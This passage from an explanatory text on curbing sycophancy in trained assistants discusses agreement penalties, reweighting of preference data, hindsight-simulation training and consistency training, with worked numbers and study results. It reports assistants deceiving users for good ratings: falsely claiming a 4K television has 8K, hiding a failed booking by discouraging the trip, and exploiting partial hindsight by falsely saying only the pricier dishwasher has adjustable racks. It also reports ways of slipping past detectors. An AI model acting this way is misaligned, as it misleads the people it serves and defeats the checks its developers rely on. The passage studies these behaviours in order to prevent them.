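A developer can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with users who are wrong. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. When the user's belief is false, the assistant receives the corrected reward

r − λ · A

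where r is the original reward. When the belief is true, the reward stays the same. The penalty λ is

λ = max(0, (1/k) · ln(M₁/M₀))

Here k is the optimisation pressure. M₁ is the average of e^(k · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If training without the penalty would not increase agreement, the formula sets the penalty to zero.

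In the earlier bakery example, every praising answer scored 1.10, every answer about the rent scored 0, and the starting model praised the plan 30% of the time. With k = 1, M₁ is about 3 and M₀ is 1, so the penalty is ln 3, or 1.10. This cancels the advantage of praise, so the model still praises the plan 30% of the time instead of 56%.

The penalty needn't equal the difference in average reward. In another earlier example, every praising answer scored 1, while nine in ten answers about the rent scored 0 and the tenth scored 5. At k = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.37, although the average rewards differ by 0.5. At k = 1 it is zero, because the answer that scored 5 already makes training favour honesty.

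Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction keeps agreement from rising above its original level and otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. The assistant can still use the same ratings to learn that people like clear explanations. But the correction is only guaranteed to prevent an increase, so if the original model praised 30% of bad plans, the corrected one may too.

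To apply the penalty, the developer has to know that the bakery can't afford the rent and that the answer agrees with the man, but not why he pressed thumbs-up or whether anyone manipulated him. The penalty covers only beliefs users already hold. When an assistant falsely reports a successful booking, it creates the false belief itself, so there may be no existing belief for it to agree with.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical. A single penalty for all prompts guarantees only that agreement won't rise *on average*, so it could rise for business plans while falling for arithmetic. The developer also needs an automatic way to detect agreement. An assistant might learn to evade detection by mentioning only a plan's strengths to imply that it is sound, much as steering got past the veto models.

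Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties and got inconsistent results. A penalty for endorsing people who were at fault eliminated this behaviour in one training run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. These failures show that a penalty can be hard to apply, but they don't show that the theory is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the formula above.

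### Changing which claims and users count

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Meta researchers, proposes that developers sort preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, what it is about, and how open the user seems to disagreement. Developers could then reweight each group so that the data don't reward agreement where users need correction.

Suppose 900 comparisons involve true claims, and the agreeing answer wins 80% of them. Another 100 involve false claims, and the correcting answer wins 60% of those. If a reward model can't tell true claims from false ones, it is trained on data in which agreement wins 760 times out of 1,000, a lead of 1.15 in log-odds. Without judging any rating mistaken, the developer could count each comparison about a false claim nine times. Agreement would then win 1,080 times out of 1,800, and its lead would fall to 0.41.

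This remedy depends on raters preferring correction when the claim is false. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that supported invalid moral and interpersonal claims, so giving those votes more weight would make the problem worse. The developer would have to give those votes less weight or ask different people. The Meta researchers also recommend more representative groups of raters, but they did not train a model to test either proposal.

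Another option is to remove the ratings of users who want validation, since training without such users barely changed the assistant that Zhang and colleagues studied. But the researchers knew what each simulated user wanted because they had chosen it. When they tried to infer this from users' opening messages, the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two groups) was only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

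Suppose a developer could correctly classify 63% of validation-seekers and 63% of other users. In the system's standard mix, where validation-seekers made up 24.6% of users, removing everyone classified as one would reduce their share to about 16% and discard 43% of all conversations. That probably wouldn't prevent endorsement from rising, since Zhang and colleagues saw it rise even when the share was 12%. The developer might learn more from whole conversations than from opening messages, but would then be relying partly on how people reacted to the assistant.

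Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward being challenged, which avoids having to identify anyone. In the earlier example, 25 of every 100 users preferred validation by 3 points and the other 75 preferred candour by half a point. Adding 13 users who preferred candour by 3 points would be just enough to make candour score higher overall. These users could be simulated, but someone would have to decide how many to add and how strongly they should prefer being challenged.

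### Rating the answer after seeing the outcome

*Hindsight feedback* is a rating that someone gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of following an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*) to train on such ratings without making people live through bad advice. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model acting as a *world model* simulates what happens next. The user or another evaluator then rates the assistant after seeing that outcome.

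The aim is to stop the assistant from earning a good rating by raising false hopes. Let U be the benefit that the user gets from a decision. The two kinds of rating then estimate different things:

- immediate rating ≈ average of U, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight rating ≈ average of U, given what the world model predicts

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and U is 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely says that a cheap 4K set has 8K. If the shopper is 95% sure that it does, the purchase seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. After the shopper learns the truth, it is worth −1. The assistant can raise the first figure by being more convincing, but not the second, as long as the developer keeps the assistant's claims out of the world model's prompt.

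Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In each task, the assistant could see the features of three options, but the user had to ask about them. They collected 10,000 training comparisons per task, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play the user, predict the outcomes and give the ratings. They trained two smaller Llama models as assistants, using several common methods.

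Each decision's score was its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2, the older of the two assistants, trained with a separate reward model. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

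| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, customers were less satisfied but better off.

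The researchers then had 200 people test assistants based on the newer Llama 3. Each person shopped for one item by choosing questions and reading one assistant's pre-written answers. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could then keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
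| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer who compared them by thumbs-ups at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were imaginary, but the participants were real and the mistakes were easy to understand, so this is good evidence that ratings can become more accurate when people learn the facts.

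Hindsight training on shopping also improved results on unrelated tests. The average score on tests of whether models make things up rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. The effect on sycophancy was small. One measure of it, how much answers shift to suit a user's preferences, fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight training and rose to 0.700 with immediate ratings.

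### When the simulated future is wrong

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to lie. If it gets a television's resolution wrong at random, the assistant gains nothing by making false claims about it. This helps explain why simulating outcomes with the assistant's own, weaker model still worked fairly well.

Systematic errors in the world model are more serious. Suppose a successful bakery is worth 1 to its owner and a failed one −2, and that 70% of bakeries like this one fail. Opening it is then worth 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1 on average. If the world model wrongly predicts that only 30% will fail, opening it seems to be worth 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. Hindsight training would then reward the assistant for encouraging the man, even if it never told him anything it had reason to think was false.

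Shopping mostly avoids this difficulty because a list of features shows whether a television meets the requirement, so the world model has to predict very little. No list can show whether someone should leave a partner, and the answer might look different after a month than after five years.

Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to what people would say if they could see everything that followed. Suppose each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at each step varies by at most R. If someone sees N steps after the conversation, the unseen future can change a comparison between two answers by at most

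γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a possible total of 10. The result assumes that the outcomes are realistic and the user's preferences don't change. So it doesn't cover Alice, whose assistant made her content with the unhealthy diet she had asked it to prevent. Showing her the consequences wouldn't make her lower her rating if she no longer minded them.

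An assistant can also exploit what hindsight leaves out. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The assistant trained on hindsight says that only A has them. The customer buys A, finds that its racks are adjustable and has no reason to complain. The researchers call this partial hindsight because the customer learns about the chosen option but not the others. Revealing every option would expose the false claim, but real customers seldom get that much information.

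The simulated raters also need more testing. Their choices matched the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios tested, but a simulator that matches the majority in only 75% of scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. These scenarios also came from the shopping task, which leaves much less room for disagreement than personal advice does.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) looks further ahead, using a world model to simulate how advice might affect society, such as the effect of an economic policy on employment, and using the results to improve the advice. Such effects are much harder to check than the resolution of a television. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements over time, because they find it hard to evaluate something before experiencing its effects. Real follow-ups avoid simulation errors, but they are slow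 and many people won't answer. Developers also rarely measure long-term outcomes, according to *Position*, the paper that argues for training assistants for well-being, and such outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

### What each method needs to know

A developer can also reduce sycophancy without using ratings. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method in which a model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 equals. The developer then trains it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong one. The method works only when the user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer. A runner who asks for encouragement before a marathon can reasonably expect a different reply than one who asks for a training plan.

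| Method | What the developer has to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Veto model | Whether a conversation is harmful | Harm that looks like ordinary advice |
| Agreement penalty | Whether the user's belief is false, and whether the answer agrees | Implied agreement, and false beliefs that the assistant creates |
| Reweighting by validity | Whether each claim is true | Subjects on which raters prefer the wrong answer |
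| Removing users by type | What each user wants | Users who don't reveal it |
| Hindsight feedback | What would happen if the user followed the answer | Consequences that nobody shows the rater, and changes in what the user wants |
| Consistency training | Which parts of a message shouldn't affect the answer | Flattery that doesn't depend on those parts |

None of these methods strictly needs a definition of manipulation. The veto models mostly checked for harm, though in the booking setting the researchers also gave the model a definition of deception. The agreement penalty and reweighting depend on facts about the user's claim, and hindsight feedback on facts about what happens later. A developer who has those facts can often correct the reward without working out how the answer influenced anyone.

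A concept of manipulation would be most useful for identifying the steering that the veto models missed. "Are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" may be a sensible question. The objection is that the assistant learned to ask it because the booking had failed and discouraging the trip earned better ratings than admitting the failure. This is close to Pepp and colleagues' proposed condition for manipulation, since the assistant asks the question partly because of its effect on people.

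A developer could look for this pattern by comparing how often the assistant mentions bad weather after successful and failed bookings. If the rates are 5% after successes and 60% after failures, and the forecasts are similar in both groups, the weather probably doesn't explain the difference. The developer could then penalise the whole pattern, even though some of the travellers it discouraged would have had a miserable time in New York.
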